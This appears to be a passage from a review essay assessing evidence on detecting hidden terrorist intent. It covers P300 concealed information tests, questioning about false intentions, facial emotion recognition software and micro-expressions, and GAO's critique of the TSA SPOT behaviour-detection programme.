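*A mock terrorism application of the P300-based concealed information test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2011) tried this on people who had planned an attack but not carried it out. Twelve students read a briefing that described four bombs, four sites in Houston and four dates in July. They spent about half an hour reading it, choosing one of each and writing a letter to an imaginary superior explaining their choices. Another twelve planned a holiday. Each student then completed three 25-minute blocks, one showing cities, one months and one types of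 attack. Each block contained one true detail (Houston, July or bomb) and five false ones.

To score a student, the computer drew 1,000 random samples from the recordings and counted those in which the response to the true detail was larger than the average response to the others. All twelve planners scored above the cut-off of 900, the lowest with 903, and no holiday planner scored above 690.

The researchers then analysed the data as if they did not know the plot. The computer treated whichever item produced the largest response as the suspected detail and compared that response with the second largest. It flagged ten of the twelve planners and none of the others, and correctly identified 21 of the 36 details, compared with about six expected from guessing.

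This result is impressive, but the sample was very small. Zero false positives among 12 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent. Meixner and Rosenfeld chose the cut-off for flagging planners in the second analysis after seeing the data, and they acknowledge that police could not do this. They also excluded three students because Houston or July had personal meaning for them, and investigators could not exclude real suspects in this way. But they point out that real terrorists would have spent far longer planning and might respond more strongly.

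The design also limits what can be inferred about intent. The researchers tested all the planners on the same three details from the briefing, and never on choices the students had made themselves. An informer or a police analyst who had read the same briefing would presumably have recognised Houston too, but the experiment included nobody like that. In a separate experiment that Ben-Shakhar describes, skin conductance was about equally effective after planning a mock crime and after committing one. This is some evidence that plans leave a detectable memory, but people can also remember plans they have rejected.

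### Later estimates of accuracy

In *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories* (2014), Meixner and Rosenfeld also perfectly separated 12 people who saw items related to their own recent activities from 12 who saw only unrelated items.

A different team had less success with a mock attack in *P300-Based Memory Detection Applied to a Mock Terrorism Scenario* (Funicelli, Salphati and colleagues, 2024). They showed 41 students pictures of an accomplice, a crime scene and a bomb. The accuracy index ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 depending on the picture. Combining the three pictures gave 0.79 for guilty students who did nothing to beat the test and 0.90 for those who tried to suppress their memories, so suppression seems to have made them easier to detect. The study used pictures and a different scenario, so it was not an exact replication, but it suggests that perfect separation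 is not typical.

The largest recent review, *Decoding deception with the P300* (Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It pooled 54 sets of results and measured the effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The mean was 1.59, down from 1.89 in an earlier meta-analysis. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, 1.59 corresponds to an accuracy index of about 0.87, almost the same as the median of 0.86 for the polygraph in the laboratory.

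The test detected hidden personal details, such as the participant's own name, better (d = 1.95, or an index of 0.92) than details of a mock crime (d = 1.11, or 0.78). Part of this gap comes from experiments in which guilty participants used countermeasures that almost completely defeated an older version of the test. The newer version, which Meixner and Rosenfeld used, resists countermeasures much better. Skin conductance may work at least as well as brain waves. Ben-Shakhar cites a meta-analysis in which mock-crime studies using skin conductance had an average d of 2.1.

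Knappe and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between 0.31 and 2.87, which ranges from barely useful to nearly perfect. All their studies took place in laboratories, mostly with healthy young students. The concealed information test is therefore not clearly more accurate on average than the polygraph. Its advantages are that researchers can explain well why it works and that examiners can control the risk to innocent people.

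### From one suspect to a crowd

The test is most useful when the police already suspect a plot. For example, they might have arrested a man and know from intercepted messages which city, month and weapon the plotters chose. If none of this has reached the press, the man has no other connection with the city, and he responds strongly to all three details, that is good evidence that he knows about the plot.

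An airport checkpoint offers none of these conditions. Without a suspected plot, screeners have no true detail to put on the screen. Meixner and Rosenfeld's test took 75 minutes, not counting the time to attach electrodes. It also required people to pay attention, and an uncooperative passenger could look away. To check attention, the researchers had participants repeat words aloud, and they dropped two who made too many mistakes.

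If a screener used a general word such as "bomb" instead, soldiers, airline crew and anyone who had just read the security notices might also find it more significant than "umbrella". The low false positive rate depends on innocent people finding all the alternatives equally plausible, and they no longer would. Rosenfeld himself told Time that the test "has limited application" and that counterterrorism investigators would need prior intelligence to know what to look for.

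One possible way round this is to test for expertise instead of knowledge of a plot. *Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports no errors in 76 tests, some of which looked for knowledge specific to explosives experts. Farwell's listed affiliation includes the name Brainwave Science, and this commercial interest makes independent replication especially important. Even a perfect test for explosives expertise would flag bomb-disposal officers as well as bomb-makers.

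### Searching a group for an unknown target

Defenders of the test have a better answer when the police have suspects but do not know the target. The police can show the suspects a list of possible targets and see which one produces the strongest reaction. If they have several members of a cell, they can average the reactions, so that one person's private association with a listed target such as Marseille matters less. Japanese police already use a searching version of the test to look for things like a murder weapon, though Ben-Shakhar knew of no research on its validity as they use it.

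*Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach* (Meijer, Bente and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on 20 groups of five students. Each group secretly chose a country, a city and a street for a mock attack, each from a list of five. The experimenter measured the skin conductance of all five members at once. If the group reacted strongly enough to Italy, for example, the next question listed five Italian cities, and so on.

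| Stage | Groups tested with the right answer on the list | Correct | Wrong | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| City | 19 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Street | 13 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The method found the exact street for seven of the 20 groups, whereas a guess would be right about once in 125 attempts. It gave a wrong location for four groups and no location for nine. Of the four wrong answers, two had the right country and city, and two had only the right country. This information could be valuable to police trying to stop an explosion.

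However, the conditions favoured the method, because every suspect was a planner and the first list always contained the answer. In the two cases where the experimenter followed up the wrong city, the right street was not on the list, but the group's reactions still pointed to a street. Meijer and colleagues also simulated groups who knew nothing, and found that the method would pick out an option in 21 percent of them. An investigator who did not already know that the group was guilty could easily go to the wrong place.

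Other research relaxes some of these conditions. Ben-Shakhar describes a reanalysis of three older data sets in which algorithms could usually find the hidden details even when some of the people tested did not know them, as long as at least two, and preferably five or more, did. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, replaced the list with a dot moving along a road on a map. They showed it to 81 people, after telling about half of them where a bomb was. The accuracy index was only about 0.7. Searching the quarter of the road around a person's strongest skin response would have found the bomb about 45 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

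*Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness* reports the most striking result. Participants chose a mock target and then watched faces, names and places flash by almost too quickly to see. The researchers identified every target correctly from the participants' eye movements. This method needs no electrodes and may be hard to fake, but the target was again one of eight options on the screen. All these methods can narrow down a list of possibilities about people who are already under suspicion, but they do not help to find suspects in a queue.

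### Lies about what a person is about to do

An officer can ask any traveller about his plans without knowing a secret detail. A hijacker who replies that he is going to a conference is stating a false intention, which *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* defines as a future action that a person claims he will perform but does not intend to. Such lies might show in what people say. People who are committed to doing something often form vivid mental images of it, according to *Been there before?*, so a traveller with a made-up plan should describe it in less detail.

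*Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* cites Granhag and Mac Giolla for the view that the principles of detecting lies about the past may also apply to lies about the future. But it adds that people imagine future events in less detail than they remember past ones, so honest and dishonest answers may differ less when they concern the future.

Vrij, Granhag and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind at a British international airport in 2011. Passengers who lied about the purpose of their trip gave answers that were as detailed as those of passengers who told the truth, but less plausible. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, list 13 experiments, including this one. Of the 12 that measured detail, six found no difference, two found that liars gave less detail, and two found that they gave more. In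 the other two, the result depended on the question.

The most promising of these results came from asking unexpected questions. In a 2013 experiment by Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues with 70 participants, liars and truth-tellers gave similar answers about what they intended to do. When the interviewer asked how they had planned it, the liars' answers were much shorter and less detailed. A liar may rehearse a cover story without inventing the planning behind it, which would explain the difference.

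Bogaard and colleagues tried the same approach and found no such effect. Half of their students prepared to install a virus on a university computer and pretended it was a presentation program, while the other half really meant to install that program. An interviewer stopped them before they could plug in their USB sticks. The liars' answers were no less detailed or plausible than the truth-tellers', even to the questions about planning, and a computer count found that the liars mentioned more details about time. Asking people to describe their plans backwards may do harm. When Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, observers misjudged more of the truth-tellers.

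A direct replication of a study of ferry passengers also failed. In the original, passengers between Portsmouth and Caen answered a question about their timetable for the day, and truth-tellers mentioned more specific times than liars (d = 0.54). Even if real, this effect would correspond to an accuracy index of only about 0.65. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, repeated the experiment with 79 passengers on a Dutch ferry and found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction (d = -0.14). Their sample had a 77 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so the result is evidence against an effect of that size but does not rule out a much smaller one.

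Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the results differed partly because about 82 percent of the Dutch passengers had made the trip before, so liars could describe an earlier visit instead of inventing one. An attacker could do the same, or book a place at a real conference and attend it before carrying out his plan. His answers about the conference would then describe a true intention, with the detail that the theory predicts for an honest traveller.

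## Inferring emotion from faces and bodies

An attacker who answers a question truthfully may still be afraid or angry. Developers of affect recognition software, also called emotion recognition software, try to detect such feelings from the face, voice or body. Many of them rely on basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous. It holds that people everywhere share a few emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and that each has its own facial expression. Angry people, for example, are supposed to lower their brows and tighten their lips, while frightened people gasp with wide eyes. US airport officers have had training based on these ideas.

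The theory allows for some variation: a furious employee may smile at her boss because of social norms, which Ekman called display rules. But if people departed from the typical expressions too often, nobody could infer feelings from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) tested the popular version of the theory, in which a scowl reveals anger much as a fingerprint identifies a person. It traces the supposed expressions to Charles Darwin, who took them from drawings and photographs without systematically observing what angry or frightened people did.

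### From muscle movements to emotion labels

A typical program first finds the face in each video frame and estimates which muscles have moved. Researchers usually describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System (Ekman and Friesen, 1978), which gives each visible movement a number. Raising the inner eyebrows is action unit 1, for example, and lowering the brows is action unit 4. The system assigns no emotion to these movements. The program then converts combinations of them into emotion scores. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used iMotions software, which estimates 17 action units and scores seven emotions from 0 to 100.

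Researchers can check software's estimates of muscle movement against those of trained human coders. Barrett and colleagues report agreement above 90 percent for posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 competition using everyday photographs, accuracy was below 83 percent. Software may have improved since then, and more training data should help.

However, better tracking does not show that a lowered brow means anger. Developers usually take that link from basic emotion theory or from people who have labelled pictures. In a 2021 study by Cowen and colleagues, English speakers in India labelled more than 186,000 short YouTube clips with emotion words. A neural network learned to reproduce their judgements and then classified faces in over six million videos. Barrett (2022) objects in *Context Reconsidered* that nobody knew what the people in the videos felt. A scowling man might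 have been angry, concentrating or suffering from gas. A network that matched its labellers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse agreement between viewers with accuracy. If 90 out of 100 people call an actor's face angry, they agree about how it looks, but they haven't detected anger, because he was only following instructions. This problem affects much of the research, since two thirds of facial perception studies from 2000 to 2020 used just four sources of mostly posed pictures.

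Even the agreement depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In most studies, people choose from a short list of emotion words. Barrett cites a meta-analysis made up almost entirely of such studies. Participants in Western countries chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time, and participants in cultures less similar to Western ones did so 72 percent of the time. A short list rules out answers such as "puzzled", which people readily give for a scowl when they can choose their own words. People can also learn the expected answer from the list. American children who took a test of this kind learned to call an invented "blowfish" face "pax" about as consistently as they labelled the supposedly universal faces. But short lists may not explain all of the agreement, because Cowen and colleagues got similar results when people could choose from 600 emotion terms.

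Context can also overturn a confident judgement about a face. Barrett shows a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows Serena Williams celebrating after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

### How often angry people scowl

Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl. People must scowl often when they are angry (reliability, which corresponds to sensitivity in a screening test) and seldom when they are not (specificity, which means a low false positive rate). Both findings must generalise across situations and cultures. Finally, the people who scowl must really be angry (validity).

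Validity is the hardest condition to test because no instrument measures anger directly. Researchers ask people what they feel, or assume that an insult has made them angry. People can misreport their feelings, and an insult may amuse them, so every estimate of how often angry people scowl relies on an imperfect measure of anger.

Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people in which the expected facial expression appeared in 19 percent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15 to 25 percent depending on the emotion. The usual standard for strong evidence is about 70 percent. Most studies did not report how often the same expression appeared without the emotion, so the false positive rate is largely unknown.

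Happy people do not always smile. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed the smile that researchers associate with genuine happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

Even professional actors, who earn their living by making emotions recognisable, seem to fit the theory poorly. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors playing detailed written scenes, such as a biker watching a Porsche reverse into his Harley. Volunteers rated the emotions in the scenes without seeing the photographs, and trained coders recorded the actors' facial movements. The actors scowled in about 30 percent of the 128 scenes that were mainly about anger, and about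 half of all their scowls came from other scenes. This implies roughly 38 scowls in the anger scenes and a similar number in the others.

| | Anger scene | Other scene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | 38 | 38 | 76 |
| No scowl | 90 | 438 | 528 |
| Total | 128 | 476 | 604 |

The actors scowled in about 30 percent of anger scenes and 8 percent of other scenes, a likelihood ratio of nearly 4. A scowl was about as informative as a failed polygraph test in the median laboratory study. Half of the scowling actors were playing anger, but only because more than a fifth of the scenes were about anger. If one traveller in 100 were angry and the same rates applied, fewer than 4 percent of scowling travellers would be angry.

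The theory did better for fear, happiness and surprise, which the actors portrayed with moderate consistency. But context mattered more than the face. When volunteers saw a photograph together with its scene, their ratings correlated at 0.84 with ratings of the scene alone and at 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. Still photographs leave out the timing of an expression, which may carry information, and actors are only portraying emotions. However, actors want the viewer to understand them, unlike a person hiding a plan.

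### The dispute over spontaneous expressions

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that had measured both people's emotions and their facial expressions. On average, the full predicted expression appeared in about 13 percent of cases where people felt the emotion. Counting partial expressions as well raised the figure to about 23 percent. The average correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the predicted expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions studied do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signals.

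In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also criticised the decision to leave some studies out of the main analyses, including studies that compared the same person at different times. They thought that including more of this evidence would have made the association stronger.

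Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an association can be large by the standards of psychology and still reveal little about one person. Suppose that anger and scowling both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.30. About 60 percent of people who are angrier than average would scowl more than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. That difference is useful to a psychologist studying whether anger and scowling are linked, but an officer who used scowls to decide which travellers were angrier than average would misjudge about four in ten.

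Barrett makes a similar reply to Witkower and colleagues. People show at least a partial scowl in about 35 percent of anger episodes, so an observer who relies on scowls will miss the other 65 percent. The studies that compare people with themselves could still matter for some uses. A program trained on how a person's face usually moves might detect changes in their mood better than one that compares them with strangers. But a checkpoint camera will have little or no earlier footage of most travellers.

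### What current software detects

In a study published in June 2026, Choi and colleagues tested software on spontaneous expressions. They analysed data from 148 Korean adults who each sat alone with a laptop and a webcam and watched clips chosen to provoke joy, anxiety or sadness. The software's scores correlated with people's reported feelings at 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, which was not statistically significant. The typical participant rated the sad clips 7.3 out of 9 for sadness, but the software's median score for negative expression was almost the same during sad clips as during neutral ones.

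The researchers also made the software's task easier by combining sadness, fear and disgust into one negative score, partly because the software agreed better with a human rater on the combined score. The correlation for anxiety therefore does not show that the software could tell fear from sadness. The participants also had no reason to hide their feelings, although stronger stimuli than video clips might have produced clearer expressions.

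Software may nevertheless be at least as good as people at this task. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, from January 2025, reports that people typically recognise 15 to 65 percent of spontaneous expressions and software 50 to 70 percent, which means the software still mislabels three to five faces in every ten. Some researchers use these programs without claiming to measure feelings. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, also from 2025, treats the scores as measures of how a face looks.

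Using the voice and body as well as the face might improve inferences about emotion. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* describes a companion article in which Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together. If they are right, studies of six facial configurations underestimate how much people reveal. But they accept that expressions vary with culture and situation, so a system using all three would still need testing against what people actually felt.

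### Micro-expressions

Someone with a hostile plan would presumably try to control their face. Ekman argued that hidden emotions can show in micro-expressions, involuntary expressions that last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Researchers first noticed them more than half a century ago while playing films of psychotherapy sessions at different speeds. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018) explain in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* that different areas of the brain control deliberate and spontaneous facial movements, so an emotion that someone tries to suppress may show briefly before the deliberate system takes over. Ekman's company sells training in spotting micro-expressions, but *Training Emotion Recognition Accuracy* notes that there are few peer-reviewed studies of such training.

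Burgoon (2018) points out in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* that micro-expressions can expose liars only if lying produces negative emotions and these emotions cause facial movements that the liar cannot control. The movements must also be common enough to detect, and they must distinguish liars from truthful people.

Early studies gave little support to the last two claims. In one experiment that Matsumoto and Hwang describe, only 22 percent of participants showed any micro-expressions, and these made up 2 percent of all expressions. Another study examined televised appeals for the return of missing relatives, half of them made by people later convicted of killing the missing person. Micro-expressions were rare, and about equally common among the killers and the other relatives.

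Matsumoto and Hwang suspected that these studies had defined micro-expressions too narrowly. They assigned 77 people either to steal a $100 cheque or only to look at it, and filmed them at a mock checkpoint before they did so. Participants could earn up to $80 extra if the interviewers believed them, and had to stay an hour longer if an interviewer did not. Brief negative expressions distinguished the future thieves from the others when the researchers set the maximum duration at 0.4 or 0.5 seconds.

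This is the most relevant favourable result, because the lies concerned a future act and the setting resembled a checkpoint. However, it comes from one exploratory study in which the researchers tried several time limits, which increases the risk of a chance finding. The limits that worked were at least twice as long as Ekman's maximum of 0.2 seconds. The paper's listed affiliations include a private company, Humintell, so replication by another team would be valuable.

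Wider research on non-verbal signs of lying gives little reason to expect a large effect. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* cites a 116-study analysis that described the looks and sounds of deceit as "faint". Even a genuine micro-expression of anger would be ambiguous at a checkpoint, because innocent travellers also have good reason to hide irritation from the officer.

### Emotional patterns in the heart and skin

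Heart rate and sweating may not be a better guide to emotion than the face, even though they are harder to control. Siegel and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, the most comprehensive that Barrett and colleagues found, did not confirm that each emotion has a distinct bodily pattern. For example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and it can also rise during other emotions. Individual experiments often find combinations of measures that separate one emotion from another, but these combinations differ from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and similar participants.

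Some researchers still expect to find such patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* argues that emotions evolved to prepare the body for different actions and should therefore change it in different ways. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that current measures may be too crude to capture how the body varies with the situation. The failure to replicate a pattern does not prove that none exists, but developers have no established pattern to build a detector on.

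Fear and anger, the emotions of most interest at a checkpoint, may be especially hard to tell apart. According to *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults*, both mainly activate the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to respond to threats.

### Differences between groups

A system that worked well on average could still fail for particular groups. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a February 2026 review, reports that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear are broadly similar across cultures, which supports part of Ekman's theory. But East Asian groups tend to restrain their expressions more, so a program with one threshold for everyone might miss more of their emotions. In a study of 12 countries, people in more individualist cultures furrowed their brows more often, so a program that treats furrowed brows as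 anger might flag them more often.

The shape of a face can also mislead software. Choi and colleagues checked recordings with unusually high scores and found that the program had mistaken make-up or eyebrow shape for sadness, naturally large eyes for fear, and the resting shape of the lips for disgust. The researchers could exclude these people from their analysis, but an airport using the same program might stop them for questioning. During the anxiety clips, the software's scores correlated with reported anxiety at 0.31 among men and 0.11 among women, although this gap is small enough to be due to chance.

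Neurological differences may also matter. *Mismatching Expressions*, from January 2026, reports that autistic people's expressions can look more or less intense than other people's, depending on the part of the face. Barrett cites research by Rhue and by Domnich and Anbarjafari as further evidence that biases enter machine-learning studies of emotion.

People from different cultures can disagree about what a facial expression means. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently interpreted the gasping, wide-eyed face, which basic emotion theory treats as fear, as a threat to attack. The same face could therefore suggest a frightened traveller to one screener and a dangerous one to another. This finding concerns how the islanders interpret pictures and does not show what their own faces do when they are afraid. In 2019 Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous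 expressions during emotional events in a small, remote society.

### From an emotion to a plan

Even if a program correctly labels a traveller's emotion as "fear", the screener does not know whether she is afraid of flying or afraid that someone will find a bomb in her bag.

*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) gives the example of someone who smiles, holds your gaze and comes very close. You might conclude that they like you, which may be right on a date but is probably wrong in a boxing ring or on a used-car lot. Without other evidence, an observer has to guess what caused the behaviour and what will happen next.

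Even knowing the cause of a person's emotion would not reveal what they plan to do. A man may be furious with an airline and intend only to complain in writing.

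## Inferring threat from observed behaviour: the US airport programme

For about ten years, the US government paid officers to stand near airport checkpoints and look for passengers who seemed stressed, afraid or deceptive. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, called the programme Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Its aim, according to TSA's strategic plan, was "finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

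Much of the public evidence about SPOT comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), TSA tried the method at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004 to see whether officers could carry it out in a working airport, but nobody checked whether it found dangerous people. TSA began national deployment in fiscal year 2007. By fiscal 2012, it had spent about $900 million on the programme and had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports.

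### How officers chose passengers

The officers worked in pairs and followed a points system:

1. **Observation.** They scanned the queue, chatted briefly with passengers and looked for clusters of behaviour that differed from what was normal at that checkpoint. Their procedures listed 94 signs, each worth a certain number of points.
2. **Referral search.** If a passenger's points reached a threshold, the officers took him aside, along with anyone travelling with him. Screeners patted him down and searched his bags, while the officers checked his documents and made casual conversation to find out what explained his behaviour. They added points for any new signs.
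3. **Police referral.** If the total passed a higher threshold, or the officers found something like a false passport, they called the police. The police could question the passenger, check for a criminal record, and release, detain or arrest him.

TSA estimated that an officer could meaningfully observe an average passenger in less than 30 seconds, and that a referral search took 13 minutes. In two internal analyses, it assumed that an officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds. The agency was not collecting the data needed to check this.

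Officers searched roughly one in every 16,000 passengers across the programme in fiscal 2011 and 2012, when about 1.3 billion people passed through checkpoints at SPOT airports. This estimate scales up from the 49 airports GAO examined, which accounted for about three quarters of all referrals.

| Outcome at the 49 airports | Passengers | Share of those searched |
|---|---|---|
| Referral search | about 61,000 | 100 percent |
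| Police referral | about 8,700 | 14 percent |
| Arrest | 365 | 0.6 percent |

TSA's database listed the reasons for arrest as false documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". If the remaining airports made arrests at the same rate, the programme cost about $800,000 per arrest over those two years.

These figures cannot show whether SPOT found any terrorists. In February 2013 officials said the Federal Air Marshal Service had forwarded 50 to 60 referrals to other agencies to check for ties to terrorism. Those agencies rarely, if ever, told TSA what they found.

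### What unaided observers can detect

GAO first reviewed four meta-analyses of whether people can detect deception by watching. They covered more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years and put observers' average accuracy at the 54 percent mentioned earlier, barely better than guessing. If the errors fall equally on liars and truthful people, an observer flags 54 percent of liars and 46 percent of truthful people. A flag then multiplies the odds that someone is lying by less than 1.2, compared with about 3.5 for a failed polygraph test in the median laboratory study.

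Professional experience does not seem to help people detect lies. A 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo found no difference in accuracy between people trained in fields such as law enforcement and people without such training.

One reason may be that the popular signs of lying are poor clues. Fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact, which are among the most studied, correlate only weakly with deception. A 2007 meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt found that liars in experiments move their hands, feet and legs less, although many people believe they move them more. An officer who treats restlessness as a sign of lying may therefore be more likely to stop honest passengers.

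The 54 percent figure comes mostly from experiments that asked people to judge whether someone was lying. SPOT officers looked for several signs at once, including signs of fear, so the figure does not measure how well they performed. But it means TSA could not assume its officers had a useful skill, and needed evidence from airports.

GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in a country it does not name. Security officials were more likely to want to question passengers whom observers had selected for their behaviour than passengers selected at random, but the two groups also differed in appearance. When the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical attributes, officials followed up both groups at the same rate. The researchers concluded that the original difference "was more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

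A small study can miss a modest effect, and being questioned further is only a proxy outcome. Even so, the result shows why random selection can be a misleading comparison. If observers and security officials share prejudices about how a dangerous person looks, they will agree with each other even if behaviour is no guide to who is a threat.

### The 2011 validation study

The main evidence in SPOT's favour is a study that the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned in 2007 and published in April 2011. Officers at 43 airports searched 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT procedures and 71,589 selected at random. The study counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had fraudulent documents or serious prohibited or illegal items, or if they were arrested. By these measures, SPOT was 4 to 52 times better than random selection at finding high-risk passengers. A department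 official told Congress that it was nine times better.

This was an attempt to test the programme in the field, and comparing it with random selection was a reasonable start. However, GAO found that the officers had not treated the two groups equally.

The most serious problem was the points system. Suppose a passenger needed five points for a search and eight for a call to the police. A man selected for his behaviour would begin the search with at least five points, while a man selected at random would usually begin with few or none. If each then gained three points for seeming nervous as his bag was searched, the officers would call the police only for the man selected for his behaviour.

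The police can only arrest wanted passengers they encounter, so the number of arrests depends partly on how many passengers they check. Suppose two groups of 10,000 passengers each contain 100 people with outstanding warrants. If the police check 14 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other, without knowing who is wanted, they will find about 14 wanted people in the first and one in the second. Whoever selected the groups will appear to be 14 times better at finding wanted people in the first, although both contained the same number.

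The reasons for the arrests suggest that something like this happened. Every randomly selected passenger who was arrested had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item, most often drugs. Most of those arrested after a SPOT referral had neither, and were arrested for outstanding warrants, suspected illegal entry, disorderly conduct or public drunkenness. Officers looking for unusual behaviour may well be good at finding drunk people, but this is poor evidence that they can find a sober person hiding a bomb.

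The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen. They may have searched harder when they already considered someone suspicious, and expected little from a person picked at random. The contractor running the study trained them to treat everyone the same but could not ensure that they did.

The two samples were also spread differently over time. The study began at 24 airports in December 2009, but it was selecting too few random passengers, so TSA added 18 airports in July 2010. As a result, 61 percent of the random sample came from July to September, compared with 33 percent of the SPOT sample. If summer crowds contain more families and fewer people with false documents, the random sample would have fewer offenders for reasons unrelated to SPOT. Nobody measured how the share of offenders changes with the season, so the bias could also go the other way.

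Some passengers who were meant to be selected at random were not. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and took the seventh passenger. Elsewhere, local officials excluded types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. GAO thought these people were potentially lower-risk, so excluding them may have made SPOT look worse compared with random selection. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check procedures, nine of them in the last two months. The airports had also volunteered, so the results might not apply to the rest of the programme.

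GAO notes that SPOT had only a slight advantage when the study left out arrests and counted fraudulent documents and prohibited or illegal items. This is hard to reconcile with the lowest reported ratio of 4, unless GAO meant the absolute difference, which can be tiny when both rates are very low. SPOT may therefore have had some ability to find smugglers and people with false papers, but the study cannot establish how much, and it did not test whether SPOT could find attackers.

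#### Did individual signs predict anything?

A separate part of the study used records of 247,630 SPOT referrals from 2006 to 2010 to test 41 individual signs. It reported that 14 were significantly associated with at least one high-risk outcome. GAO reanalysed the full data and found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. The published study had reported no negative associations.

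Some of the negative results may be due to how passengers were selected, since everyone in the data had already scored enough points for a search. Suppose that sweating is useless as a clue and that another sign does predict smuggling. Passengers who sweated would have needed fewer points from the useful sign to enter the data, so sweating would look like evidence of innocence. The positive results are also doubtful, because the database had room for only eight behaviours per passenger and GAO had already judged it too unreliable for this kind of analysis.

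#### What a better test would look like

The comparison could have been fairer. One of the outside experts who reviewed the study suggested having some officers select passengers and others search them. If the searchers did not know how each passenger had been selected, their expectations could not favour SPOT. GAO suggested calling the police for either group only when officers found a serious prohibited or illegal item.

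TSA's 2012 plan for measuring performance included sending actors through checkpoints under conditions meant to imitate the stress a real attacker would feel. This test would have provided the ground truth that arrests lack, but only for actors. TSA had not started collecting this information when it wrote the plan.

### How much officers differed

Even a valid sign is of little use if officers cannot agree on who shows it. GAO compared the referral rates of 2,199 officers at the 49 airports. Officers averaged 1.6 referrals per 160 hours of SPOT work, or about four working weeks, but individual rates ranged from 0 to 26. At least 76 officers had no recorded part in any referral during the two years.

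Rare events produce some variation by chance, and TSA also pointed to differences between airports in airlines, types of passenger and how readily the local police responded. The data partly support TSA's explanation, because the airport accounted for more of the variation than any other factor GAO examined. Officers' characteristics, including experience, age, race and performance scores, together explained only 3 percent of it.

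However, the procedures told officers to compare each passenger with what was normal at that checkpoint, which should have removed some of the differences between airports. GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers, and 21 said that colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. Showing several officers the same passengers and comparing their scores would directly test whether they score consistently. TSA had deployed the programme for six years without doing this, though it planned such a study for 2014.

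### The department's defence

GAO recommended that TSA limit funding until it had scientific evidence that the signs could identify threats. Homeland Security rejected the recommendation. It argued that most of the research GAO cited involved trivial lies told in laboratories, whereas a suicide attacker has a great deal at stake. Cotton (2015), a TSA employee, makes the same argument in a master's thesis, *Strategic Improvements to TSA SPOT Program*.

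Cotton opens with the strongest kind of anecdote for this view. In December 1999 Ahmed Ressam tried to enter the United States from Canada with explosives in his car, intending to attack Los Angeles airport. An inspector became suspicious of his responses, and the attack never happened. The case shows that an alert officer can sometimes catch a bomber, but not how many innocent travellers give equally odd responses. The inspector was also questioning a traveller at a border, which is different from watching people in a queue.

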